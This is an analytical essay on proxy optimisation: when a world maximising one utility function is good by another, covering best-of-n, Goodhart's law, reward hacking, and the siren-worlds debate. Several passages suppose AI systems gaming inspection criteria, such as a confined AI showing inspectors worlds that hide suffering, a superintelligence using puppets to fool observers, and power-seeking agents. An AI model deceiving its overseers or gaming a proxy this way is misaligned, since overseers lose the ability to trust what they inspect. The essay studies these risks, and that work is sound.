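# Is a world optimised for one utility function good by another? Correlation, reversal and whether the peaks coincide

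## The question and the terms it needs

A utility function assigns a number to every possible world, ranking them from worse to better by some standard. The standard may be one person's preferences, the welfare of a population, or the score that engineers trained a machine to raise. Two utility functions seldom rank all worlds the same way. This becomes a problem when someone picks a world because it scores very high on one function, but then has to live in it and judges it by the other.

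U is the function that the search maximises, and V is the function used to judge the result. The literature also calls U the proxy, the measure, B or g, and V the true goal, A or f, but nothing in the mathematics makes V truer than U. V may be what the designer of U was trying to capture, or it may belong to someone the designer never had in mind. A "world" can be quite small, such as a pattern of traffic or a single answer from a language model, as long as both functions can score it.

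Even if U and V tend to rise together among ordinary worlds, a world with a very high U may not be good by V. A hard search for high U returns an extraordinary world, where the tendency may not hold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could fail, argues that a positive correlation in some reference distribution does not establish that whatever maximises U also maximises V. It also rejects the opposite inference, that stronger optimisation of U always lowers V. The effect on V depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

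### Correlation belongs to a distribution

Correlation puts a number on "tend to rise together". Draw worlds at random, and note for each how far its U lies above or below the average U and how far its V lies above or below the average V. Multiply the two deviations, average the products, and divide by the two standard deviations:

corr(U, V) = E[(U − E[U]) · (V − E[V])] / (sd(U) · sd(V))

The result lies between −1 and +1. It is positive when worlds with above-average U mostly have above-average V.

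Every symbol in that formula depends on how the random draw works, so El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, fix a probability distribution over the options before they write down any correlation. The base distribution is the distribution over worlds before any optimisation, and there are several reasonable candidates. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* offers two readings, our beliefs about the outcome if we do nothing and our beliefs if we take some default action. For a language model, the natural base is the distribution of answers the model gives before tuning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also allow a base made of neural networks already trained for 100,000 steps, so the base need not be chaotic.

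An example with five worlds shows how much the base distribution matters. Suppose their scores (U, V) are (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 10), (4, 8) and (5, 7), and the base distribution makes them equally likely. The average U is 3 and the average V is 5.8. The products of the deviations average 3.4 and the standard deviations are about 1.41 and 3.31, so the correlation is about 0.73. Most people would call U a decent guide to V at that level. If the base distribution changes so that only the last three worlds can occur, again with equal chances, the correlation becomes about −0.98, even though each world's scores stay the same.

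The statement "U and V correlate at 0.73" is incomplete without a named distribution. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts a score as a proxy only relative to a base policy, meaning a standard way of behaving, under which the score correlates with the true reward. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do, but the correlation need not hold when cars drive in ways people never do.

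### Two measures of pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects worlds for high U. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n, which draws n worlds from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest U. Pressure is usually measured on a logarithmic scale. Best-of-n exerts log₂ n bits, so n = 1 exerts none and each doubling of n adds one bit.

The scale goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, which asks how small a target the optimiser hit within the space of outcomes. Answering this requires a preference ordering and a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes. A result that would take a million random tries to match scores log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that "a million random tries" is not a fully rigorous notion. The base distribution makes it precise, but the number of bits then depends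 on that distribution, as the correlation does.

The other way is the Boltzmann tilt. It multiplies the probability p(x) of each world x by exp(bU(x)) and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p_b(x) = p(x) · exp(bU(x)) / Σ_y p(y) · exp(bU(y))

At b = 0 nothing changes. As b grows, probability moves from low-U worlds to high-U ones, and in a finite set it ends up entirely on the world or worlds with the highest U. The reason for using an exponential is that it gives the best trade-off between raising average U and staying close to the base distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new distribution has moved from an old one, as the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that the tilt is the only distribution that maximises average U minus a penalty of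 1/b for each unit of KL divergence from the base.

Both methods fit the general definition of an optimiser in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), at least when the set of worlds is finite and the base distribution gives each world a nonzero probability. The definition requires that zero power leaves the base distribution unchanged, that the average U never falls as power rises, and that in the limit probability concentrates where U is close to its maximum. It places no condition on how V changes as power rises.

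The two methods use U differently. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of worlds by U, so stretching the scale of U makes no difference to it. The tilt uses the actual values, so doubling U has the same effect as doubling b. KL divergence also can't serve as a common measure for the two. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had taken to be the divergence of best-of-n from the base, is only an upper bound, and sometimes a very loose one. With two equally likely outcomes, for example, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, however large n becomes, because best-of-n can at most pick the better outcome every time.

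In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in experiments on language models that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect. They advise against using KL divergence to compare amounts of optimisation across methods. The general shape of a result may still be the same across methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced best-of-n with the tilt, using 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, and the gain in the judging score followed the same square-root-logarithmic law as before.

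### Four questions

"Is a world optimised for U good by V?" runs together at least four questions, and the five-world example answers them differently.

1. *Do the peaks coincide?* A peak is a world at which a function takes its highest available value. The peak of U is (5, 7) and the peak of V is (3, 10), so they do not.
2. *How large is the regret?* Regret is the highest attainable V minus the V of the chosen world. Here it is 10 − 7 = 3.
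3. *Is there a gain over base?* This gain is the V of the chosen world minus the average V under the base distribution. It is 7 − 5.8 = 1.2, so the optimised world beats a random draw.
4. *Does more pressure still raise V?* It does at first and then it does not, as best-of-n shows:

| Worlds drawn (n) | Bits (log₂ n) | Average U of the pick | Average V of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 5.80 |
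| 2 | 1 | 3.80 | 7.16 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 4.20 | 7.48 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.43 | 7.49 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 4.58 | 7.41 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 4.89 | 7.12 |
| no limit | – | 5.00 | 7.00 |

Average V peaks at n = 4. This is the reversal, the point beyond which further optimisation of U lowers the expected V. Under the Boltzmann tilt, the reversal comes at a b slightly above 1, and the best average V is only 7.30, because the tilt spreads its probability differently. The position of the reversal and the average V reached there therefore depend on the method of search as well as on U and V. At each value of b, the rate at which the tilt raises average V equals the covariance of U and V (the correlation before division by the standard deviations) under the tilted distribution. At b = 0 this covariance is the positive 3.4 computed above, so average V rises at first.

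Regret and gain over base always add up to the distance between the best V and the average V, which here is 10 − 5.8 = 4.2. The gain is therefore positive exactly when the regret is smaller than this distance. Unlimited optimisation of U produces a world that is 3 points below the best V and 1.2 points above the average. That gain is 29% of the distance, while stopping at n = 4 gains about 40% on average.

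Laidlaw and colleagues use the second standard to define reward hacking, their term for proxy optimisation that goes wrong. A policy hacks the proxy only if its true reward falls below that of the base policy, so a mediocre result that still beats the base policy does not count. This definition is sensible for a designer who could always fall back on the base policy, but less reassuring for someone who was counting on the best available world.

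The base distribution affects the answers to the last two questions but not the first two, as long as the same peaks remain available. In the earlier version where only the top three worlds can occur, the peaks still differ and the regret is still 3. But the average V is now 8.33, so the gain over base is −1.33, and every increase in pressure lowers V. The search still ends in (5, 7), but that world is now worse than the base average instead of better.

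One answer rarely implies another. If the peaks coincide and no other world ties for the highest U, then the regret is zero and the gain cannot be negative. If there are ties, the regret depends on which of the top worlds the search returns. Different peaks do not imply a bad world, as the five-world case shows. That inference is at issue in an exchange about "siren worlds", which look excellent by the search's criterion but are not.

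Even when the peaks coincide, extra optimisation pressure does not always help. Suppose three worlds score (1, 5), (2, 0) and (3, 10) on the optimised function and V respectively, with base probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The third world is best by both functions. The average V under best-of-n still falls from 4.6 at n = 1 to 2.7 at n = 10, because ten samples often include the second world but rarely the third. By n = 100 the average has risen to 6.3, above where it started, and it approaches 10 as n grows.

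The size of a regret also needs a scale. Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change how it ranks worlds and gambles, so the correlation, the locations of the peaks, the sign of the gain and the point of reversal stay the same. But multiplying by 100 turns a regret of 3 into a regret of 300. In the example, V runs from 1 to 10, so a regret of 3 is a third of the range. In their model of a finite world, Cross and colleagues put both functions on a calibrated scale, where 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 is the best.

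### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The law is a claim about how well U tracks V once selection has begun, so it doesn't answer any of the four questions, though discussions of proxies often cite it as if it settled the matter. In the five-world example, the law holds about as strictly as it could, since U and V have a correlation of −0.98 among the three worlds with the highest U. Yet the optimised world is still better by V than the average of all five. A reader who knew only that U had stopped being a good measure of V could not have worked out the regret of 3, the gain of 1.2 or the reversal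 at n = 4.

The looseness comes partly from usage. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that wide reinterpretation may have left the term ambiguous, and they describe the failure as the stage at which further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". "Ineffective" and "harmful" are different answers to the fourth question. In their simplest case, U equals V plus random noise. Selecting for high U then selects for noise as well as value, so V predictably falls short of what U suggested, but they still expect V to be higher than it would have been without selection.

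Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, formally separate the two matters by tracking both the correlation between U and V among the selected worlds and the expected V as the threshold on U rises. In the case they call benign, the correlation falls to zero while the expected V rises to its maximum. In the strong case, the expected V falls to its minimum.

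## Different peaks do not show that an optimised world is bad

The exchange about siren worlds began with Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), a post on the forum LessWrong. Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that people who could search through all possible futures should pick a random one that looks acceptable, because this would be safer than picking the one that looks best to them. Several readers disagreed in the comments, and one framed the objection in terms of two utility functions and their peaks.

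### Armstrong's argument

Nobody can inspect every part of a possible future. Armstrong calls everything a person uses to inspect one their "inspection criteria": their values, the ways they look around, the summaries they rely on and their tricks for finding out what is really going on. U is the world's score by these criteria, and V is how good the world really is by the inspector's own values. Armstrong starts from the premise that the criteria are far simpler than a universe, so a great deal can happen in a world without affecting its score.

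To show how bad the unseen part could be, he imagines an evil superintelligent AI that people have confined to designing future worlds, showing them to human inspectors and giving honest instructions for bringing about whichever world they approve. It is free only to choose which worlds to show. It would choose a siren world, which seems irresistibly attractive but hides as much suffering as the AI can fit in without the inspectors finding it. The same danger exists without the AI, because any world it could design is already among the possible ones, and a search through all of them will come across it.

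Armstrong admits that this doesn't show that the top-ranked world is bad. Real happiness may be easier to produce than fake happiness, since a siren world also needs a way to hide its misery. Good worlds that also look wonderful may therefore outnumber siren worlds. If so, a search for the best-looking world might well return a good one.

Armstrong therefore adds a second kind of world. A marketing world is optimised to appear good, and if it is bad, the badness is an unintended side effect. For example, wiring people's mouths into a smile displays happiness more reliably than making them happy does, since happy people don't display it all day. Because a good world isn't optimised for appearances, it will probably look worse than a marketing world. Armstrong thinks extra checks don't help. If a world must look good in a summary and pass both an automated test and a human inspection, the search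 will look for worlds that meet all three conditions.

The last premise is that most acceptable worlds are good and few are siren or marketing worlds, where an acceptable world is one that inspectors would call "pretty cool" or better. Armstrong expects siren and marketing worlds to be rare because they have to meet very specific conditions. A random acceptable world is then probably good, even though the top-ranked world is probably a marketing world.

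This conclusion requires marketing worlds to be bad as well as top-ranked. The post gives several reasons why they would rank at the top, but it is more tentative about whether they are bad, saying that a marketing world "may well be a terrible world in all other respects".

### The objection

The objector accepts that the peaks probably differ. As the minimum U that a world needs to count as acceptable rises, the average V of the remaining worlds rises too at first. Eventually the threshold excludes V's best world, and the worlds that remain are highly optimised for U and less so for V. But this does not imply that U's best world has low V. Lowering the threshold lets in worlds that are better by V and also worlds that are worse. If U is the best available estimate of V, its top-ranked world is still the best bet, even though a world better by V almost certainly exists.

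The objector supports this with a model in which U and V are unrelated among the acceptable worlds. The result takes only a few lines to prove. Take n acceptable worlds with no ties in either function, and suppose that chance deals out the n values of V among them, every arrangement being equally likely whatever the values of U. Let p_i be the probability that U peaks at world i. V peaks at world i with probability 1/n, independently of U, and the p_i sum to one, so

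P(the peaks coincide) = Σ_i p_i · (1/n) = 1/n

A world picked at random also has a 1/n chance of being V's best. And since every world has the same expected V, namely the average v̄,

E[V at the peak of U] = Σ_i p_i · v̄ = v̄

With a million worlds, the peaks almost certainly differ, yet the world optimised for U is on average exactly as good by the other utility function as a random world. The same holds for any rule that picks by U alone, so changing the optimisation pressure does not change this average.

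Learning that the peaks differ does lower the expected V a little, because it rules out the best world:

E[V at the peak of U, given different peaks] = v̄ − (v_max − v̄)/(n − 1)

Suppose the V scores in the earlier five-world example, which were 1, 3, 10, 8 and 7, were shuffled at random. The expected V at U's peak would be 5.8, and learning that the peaks differ would lower it to 4.75. With a million worlds and the same best and average V, learning this would lower it by about 0.000004. In each case, the expected V of a randomly picked world would fall by the same amount if we learned that it wasn't V's best.

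The objector calls the two functions "uncorrelated", which is slightly too weak for the proof. If three equally likely worlds have (U, V) scores of (1, 0), (2, 10) and (3, 0), the correlation is zero, but V is 0 at U's peak and 3.33 on average. The proof requires U and V to be independent, or at least the expected V to be the same at every level of U.

The objector also thinks the model is, if anything, too pessimistic, because people design U to approximate V. That is reasonable but not guaranteed. In the original five-world example, U and V were positively correlated overall but negatively correlated among the worlds with the highest U.

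### Assumptions that would rescue the conclusion

The objector then looked for unstated assumptions that would make Armstrong's conclusion follow. A world optimised for U might be simpler than average, and too simple to be decent by V, or it might be more complex in a way that lowers V. The objector offers these only as guesses, and three other suggestions are more substantial.

A "random acceptable world" may mean one drawn in proportion to its probability. Likely futures are mostly ones that people would work towards, so this weighting brings human aims into the random draw but not into the choice of U's peak. Suppose that 1% of acceptable worlds are of the kind people would build, with a V of 90, and the rest have a V of 10. A uniform draw then averages 10.8. If the weighting gives the human-built worlds a 90% chance, the average becomes 82. A peak of U that is unrelated to V would be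 expected to fall far below 82, even though it is no worse than a uniform draw.

Armstrong states this assumption in one passage, which the objector apologised for having missed. He suggests considering only the futures that follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as which charities to support. That leaves 2²⁵ worlds, or about 33.6 million. They are few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them, and they depend on choices people believe to be important, so he expects at least one to be acceptable.

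The other two suggestions concern the acceptability test, which may carry information about V that U lacks. For example, suppose one die gives U, another gives V, and a world is acceptable if the total is at least 9. Ten of the 36 combinations pass.

| How the world is picked | Average V |
|---|---|
| At random from all worlds | 3.5 |
| Highest U among all worlds | 3.5 |
| At random from the acceptable worlds | 5.0 |
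| Highest U among the acceptable worlds | 4.5 |

A search that maximises U over all worlds can choose a world outside the acceptable set, so its V averages 3.5, well below that of a random acceptable world. A search restricted to the set still averages half a point less V than a random acceptable world, because the test depends on both U and V. A world with a U of 3 passes only if its V is 6, whereas a world with a U of 6 passes with a V as low as 3. Among worlds that pass, a higher U therefore tends to come with a lower V, even though the dice are independent.

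Armstrong's conclusion follows from either assumption, but neither fits his post well, because there the same inspectors use the same criteria to decide which worlds are acceptable and which one ranks first. If "acceptable" just means that U exceeds a threshold, the overall peak of U always passes, and passing adds no information about V beyond what U already gives. The objector is right that in these cases the random world does better because the broader set contains better information about V, not because the search is narrow.

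### The size of the search

Armstrong replied that what matters is whether a search includes at least one world of each kind, not their proportions. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. Best-of-n will select a siren or marketing world if the sample contains one, and otherwise an acceptable world if there is one. Armstrong suggested drawing 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds.

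His arithmetic holds up:

| Worlds drawn | Chance of no acceptable world | Chance of a siren or marketing world |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁹ | 90% | 10⁻²¹ |
| 10¹⁰¹ | 0.005% | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 10¹⁰² | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10¹²⁰ | practically 0 | 63% |
| 10¹²¹ | practically 0 | 99.995% |

If both kinds of failure are equally bad, the best search size is about 4.6 × 10¹⁰¹ draws, with a total risk of about 5 in 10¹⁹. So a moderate search can be better than both a small one and an exhaustive one.

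A commenter called Lumifer suggested a simpler method, which is to go through worlds in random order and take the first acceptable one. The chance that this world is a siren or marketing world is about 1 in 10²⁰, however long the search takes. That is roughly 47 times safer than using the best fixed number of draws, and it doesn't require knowing in advance how rare each kind of world is. Armstrong agreed that Lumifer's method was better than his own and added it to the post.

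The model is no answer to the objection, however, because it assumes the point in dispute, that the worlds at the top of the ranking are bad. Armstrong had allowed that some good worlds could look just as seductive. If these were ten times as common as siren and marketing worlds together, an unlimited search would return a good world ten times out of eleven.

The result also depends on the stipulation that bad worlds are rare. One commenter pointed out that an AI whose builders got its values almost right might produce worlds that look like siren worlds. Such AIs may be more common than ones with exactly the right values, so bad worlds would be common among the acceptable-looking ones. With one bad world for every ten acceptable ones, Lumifer's rule fails about 9% of the time, while keeping the top-ranked world fails 28% of the time even with the best sample size.

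Restricting the search to 25 decisions doesn't remove this danger. Another commenter imagined that one of the decisions is whether to buy shares in a small AI company, which years later builds a powerful AI with aims of its own. That AI would have a reason to make its future attractive to the inspectors, since their approval brings it into existence. For such cases, Armstrong had stipulated that none of the AIs people might switch on may itself be optimising for the inspection criteria.

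### Reasons to expect a bad peak

Armstrong's conclusion needs a reason to think that U's peak scores low on V, beyond the fact that it isn't V's peak. The comments contain several possible reasons.

One commenter argued that although seeming good correlates with being good among worlds in general, the correlation may turn negative among worlds that already seem very good. A world gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while exploiting a human bias stays about as easy, so at some point fooling the inspectors becomes the easier way to raise the score.

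This mechanism has a weaker effect than it seems to. Suppose that U is real quality V plus illusion, that reaching quality V takes V²/2 units of effort, and that each point of illusion takes 10 units. A search for high U raises quality until V reaches 10, which takes 50 units, and puts all further effort into illusion. With 100 units available, V is 10, while a search for V itself would have reached 14.1. With 1,000 units, V is still 10, against a possible 44.7. Between the two peaks, more quality means a lower score, as the commenter expected. The regret keeps growing as more effort becomes available, but V stays at 10, and there is no reversal unless illusion also damages quality, as wired smiles would. The commenter conceded that the best-looking world "could still be very good".

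The objector replied that such trade-offs are typical of human affairs because people have already optimised most things for several competing purposes. If someone relaxes the demand for U and takes a random world, the other goods don't come back unless somebody optimises for them.

Armstrong's own reply was that effort is limited, so if V counts apples and U counts bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. Another reader answered that the things people value tend to occur together. For example, an engineer who asks for a fast, efficient and durable car but forgets to mention aerodynamics will not get a car shaped like a brick. Somebody joked that the engineer might, if the optimiser started by removing the air. That is a fair objection to the example, which assumes that the optimiser leaves the surroundings alone, but it doesn't show that separate goods usually conflict.

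Armstrong also asked readers to compare two superintelligences. One looks after happy people whom it does not coerce. The other has puppets that it can make do anything and appear to feel anything, and an outside inspector can't tell the difference. The second can reproduce everything an observer would see in the first world, and much else, so its highest possible score is at least as high. If leaving people free ever lowers the score, the peak of U is a world of puppets, which is very bad by most people's values. One reader doubted that coercion and persuasion can be clearly separated, but this hardly affects the case of puppets that feel nothing.

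This is a much better argument than the one from different peaks, because it describes the world at the top and explains why it would be there. The objector has only assumed independence among the acceptable worlds, and that assumption fails if the easiest way to look good systematically removes what makes a world good. The objector has shown that Armstrong's conclusion needs a reason to expect this. The puppet example provides one, but only for a search with almost unlimited control over what the inspectors see.

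Armstrong later softened his position. A reader asked whether he now saw siren and marketing worlds as a warning to model one's uncertainty and preferences carefully, rather than as an argument against optimisation itself. He largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful.

Two proposals in these discussions would test the question empirically. In *damiensnyder's shortform*, damiensnyder had doubted that a bad world could seem optimal as easily as a good one, and then came across a suggested test: find the image that an image classifier rates as most cat-like, and see whether people recognise a cat. An unrecognisable image would show that the classifier's peak is far from the human one, but not that optimisation had made matters worse than chance, since a random grid of pixels doesn't look like a cat either. The other proposal, from the comments on Armstrong's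 post, is to give an AI only half of the requirements for a good world and count how often its answer also meets the other half. That count would be relevant to the dispute only if it were compared with how often random worlds that meet the stated half also meet the other half.

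## Optimised worlds compared with random, present and empty ones

Whether optimising for U makes a world "more likely to be good" can depend on what that world is compared with. The comparison could be with a random arrangement of matter, the world today, or a universe with nobody in it.

A small model shows how different these worlds can be in value. Divide the available matter into 1,000 plots, each of which can take 1,000 arrangements. One arrangement supports a happy life, worth +1 by V, one supports a miserable life, worth −1, and the other 998 support nobody. An empty world scores 0. A random world also scores 0 on average, because its expected contents are one happy life and one miserable life. Suppose the present world has 200 happy lives and 50 miserable ones, and so scores 150.

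If U is unrelated to V across all these worlds, the expected V at U's peak is 0. That is no worse than a random world or an empty one, but 150 points worse than today's. It is therefore correct to say both that the optimised world does as well as chance and that it is a catastrophe compared with today's.

The ranking of the three worlds also depends on V. If V only subtracts a point for each miserable life, an empty world scores 0, a random one averages −1 and the present one scores −50. By that standard, the peak of an unrelated U would probably be better than the present world.

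### Why the present world beats chance

People have spent a long time arranging the present world to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) uses this fact to teach simulated robots what people want. The vases in a room are intact because the person who lives there walks around them. A robot told only to reach a purple door has no reason to avoid them, and in the simulation it walked over the vase. Because a room in good order can get worse in more ways than it can get better, Shah and colleagues expect action to ruin the starting state more often than inaction does.

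A rule against changing anything doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers penalised a robot for every departure from the starting state, it broke a moving toy train to keep the train in the same place. Their own method infers the preferences that would explain the room's initial state. A robot using this method spared the train and the vase, but it broke a vase that stood far from the person's usual route, because an intact vase there was no evidence that anyone had taken care to avoid it.

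These were toy environments with hand-coded features, and the real world suits its inhabitants less well. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites estimates that 795 million people go hungry while a third of all food goes to waste, and that 68 billion animals were slaughtered for food in 2012. The present world reflects what people wanted and had the power to get. If V gives farm animals much weight, today's world may score below an empty one.

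Random arrangements do badly by most human standards because many things must go right at once. Sotala and Gloor call this the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. If a happy life needs ten independent conditions and each has a 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten is 1 in 1,024.

### The symmetry argument

The independence result for siren worlds shuffled the values of V. The symmetry argument leaves V alone and shuffles U, to represent complete ignorance about what the optimiser wants. List the N possible worlds and take any U with a single highest value. A relabelling, or permutation, keeps the same U values but assigns them to different worlds. There are N! relabellings, and (N − 1)! of them put the highest value on any particular world i. If every relabelling is equally likely,

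P(U peaks at world i) = (N − 1)! / N! = 1/N

The peak is a uniformly random world, so its expected V is again the plain average. If one world in a million is good by V, the peak has a one-in-a-million chance of being good by V.

The base distribution can still make optimisation harmful. Suppose that 90% of its probability is on today's world, which scores 150, and that the rest is spread thinly over a vast number of worlds averaging 0. Best-of-n with a randomly relabelled U then gives these results:

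| Worlds drawn (n) | Expected V of the pick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 135 |
| 2 | 135 |
| 10 | 94 |
| 100 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 |

With few draws, the search mostly finds today's world and keeps it. As the number of draws grows, today's world has to outscore more rivals on a measure unrelated to its merits. The search never selects against V, but it becomes less likely to keep the world that people had already made good.

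The plain average also depends on how the list divides up the possibilities. Suppose each plot has three miserable arrangements instead of one, along with one happy arrangement and 996 lifeless ones. A random world then averages −2. If we count all the lifeless arrangements as one possibility, the average drops to −400, although nothing physical has changed. We can't determine which list is right from our ignorance about U alone.

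### Real objectives are not symmetric

The more serious objection is that nobody has objectives like this. The model contains 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible worlds, and under a typical relabelling, two worlds that differ in a single plot have unrelated scores. Writing down such a U would take a table with an entry for every world. The objectives that people write or train into machines are far shorter, and they refer to structure, matter and agents, such as a count of paperclips, a company's profits or the approval of a human judge.

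A symmetry among states need not extend to the actions that lead to them. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues relabel the states of an environment in which an agent moves around. In one toy case, the agent can go up to a dead end, where it stays for ever, or go left or right, where there are three other places to stay. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that, for any reward function, avoiding the dead end gives the best long-run average reward under at least three-quarters of the relabellings, roughly because three of the four places to stay lie elsewhere. The 2022 paper adds that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

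*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the general theorem about an agent's power, which is roughly how well the agent could do on average across a range of goals. If the futures open to the agent in state s include a copy, with the states relabelled, of all the futures open to it in state s′, then s gives it at least as much power as s′ under most relabellings.

An agent that stops acting leaves the present world more or less alone, but stopping is one outcome among many, so a goal chosen by random relabelling seldom makes it the best one. However, the theorem only counts relabellings and does not show which of them engineers are likely to produce.

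What a real objective refers to affects V at its peak, which is not true of a relabelled U. A U that refers only to matter, such as a paperclip count, is likely to peak at a world with few people or none, even without competition for resources. V in that world may be close to its value in an empty universe. A U that refers to agents, such as one that rewards approval, will peak at a world that contains minds, because somebody has to do the approving. V there may be very high or very low, depending on how those minds live. In both cases, V may differ from the plain average.

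### Simpler or more complex worlds

In the siren-worlds exchange, the objector guessed that an optimised world might be too simple to be decent by V. To test this in the plot model, suppose U scores each plot by the same rule and adds up the scores, as a paperclip count does. At U's peak, every plot has the same arrangement, the one that scores highest. If that arrangement is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, V is +1,000 with probability 0.1%, −1,000 with probability 0.1%, and 0 otherwise.

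| World | Average V | Chance of beating an empty world | Chance of beating the present world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random arrangement | 0 | 35% | practically 0 |
| Peak of a randomly relabelled U | 0 | 35% | practically 0 |
| Same arrangement in every plot | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Uniformity makes the optimised world less likely than a random one to beat an empty universe, and more likely to beat the present world. It does not by itself change the average, but it lowers the average if V values variety in happiness and not in misery. For example, if a second copy of a happy life adds nothing while a second copy of a miserable life counts in full, the uniform world averages about −1 and a random one about −0.4.

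An optimised world's simplicity is weak evidence that it is worse than a random one, because most random arrangements of matter are complex only in the sense that they have no short description, and few people would miss that complexity. Replacing the present world with a uniform one would lose much more, because the present world contains languages, friendships and forests.

The objector also guessed that an optimised world might be more complex in a way that lowers V. An optimiser may need factories, sensors and computers to raise its score and keep it high. Such machinery makes the world more organised than an empty one, but by most standards it has little value or disvalue of its own unless some of it can feel.

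### Minds as a by-product

Sotala and Gloor describe how an optimiser indifferent to suffering might create a great deal of it. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that builds worker robots or software agents might give them something like pain if that were the most efficient way to make them serve its goals. It might also run detailed simulations of people to study psychology, or simulate the evolution of life on Earth, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals.

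They also give a reason to expect more bad feeling than good. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing from danger, whereas positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build an individual's skills and resources. A controlling superintelligence would want its workers to avoid mistakes but might not want them to accumulate resources of their own, so it could find more use for fear than for joy.

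The theory describes evolved animals, though, and designed minds may work differently. Sotala and Gloor themselves mention that minds might respond to "gradients of bliss", moving towards greater pleasure without ever suffering. We also don't know how much simple software can feel. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, by-product suffering could be rare.

The scale of the optimised world matters as much as the sign of V. Suppose a paperclip maximiser needs one worker mind for every 50 plots. With 1,000 plots there are 20 workers, and V lies between −20 and +20, well below today's 150. With a million plots there are 20,000 workers. If they are all happy, the paperclip world is far better by V than the present one, and if they are all miserable, it is far worse than an empty one. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, so even a tiny proportion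 of that number, created as by-products, could outweigh everyone now alive.

Carl Shulman suggested in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) that minds created for other purposes might matter little compared with minds built to feel. He imagined computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy ("hedonium") and hardware that does the same for pain ("dolorium"). By symmetry, he expected by default that the two would be equally efficient. Evolution may have made injury hurt more than sex pleases, because an animal loses more offspring by dying than it gains from one mating, but designers of artificial minds wouldn't have to copy that balance. If Shulman is right, a future with moderately more hedonium than dolorium is good by a V that adds pleasure and subtracts pain. An optimiser indifferent to both supplies no such surplus, so the symmetry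 gives no reason to expect its world to be better or worse than an empty one.

The commenter Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that pain is easy to induce while pleasure is hard. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to bodily dysfunction and that artificial minds need not share this link. Another problem with the objection is that most deadly states contain nobody, so they make random worlds resemble empty ones more than miserable ones.

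Knutsson (2017), in a response to Shulman, questions whether comparing the energy efficiency of pleasure and pain is meaningful. Claiming that a joule produces as many units of pleasure as of pain requires defining those units, and he likens the comparison to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. He also notes that even if pleasure and pain took equal energy to run, the hardware for pain may take fewer resources to create. This second objection is more useful for by-product minds, since an indifferent optimiser will use whichever design takes the fewest resources to build and run.

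Others doubt that pleasure can be as good as pain is bad. The Center for Reducing Suffering discusses the view that motivation consists mainly of satisfying bothersome needs, so there may be no pleasures better than perfect contentment. If V reflects that view and scores contentment at zero, an empty universe already has the highest possible V, and any mind that an optimised world produces as a by-product either leaves V unchanged or lowers it.

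### The opposed target

Optimising an unrelated U lowers V only as a side effect. If U = −V, each gain in U is an equal loss in V. The correlation is −1 under every base distribution in which V varies, and the peak of U is the worst world by V. In the earlier five-world example, where V averages 5.8, a best-of-n search for high −V would lower the average to 3.96 at n = 2 and 1.24 at n = 10, approaching the minimum of 1 as n grows.

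How bad the worst world is depends on what V counts. With the 1,000 plots, the results are:

| What V counts | Best world | Present world | Empty world | Peak of −V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy lives minus miserable ones | 1,000 | 150 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Happy lives only | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Miserable lives only, as a negative | 0 | −50 | 0 | −1,000 |

Someone who cares only about creating happy lives has little to lose from a reversed sign compared with what the correct sign could gain. Someone who cares only about preventing misery has much more to lose than to gain, because the correct sign gains 50 points over the present and the wrong one loses 950.

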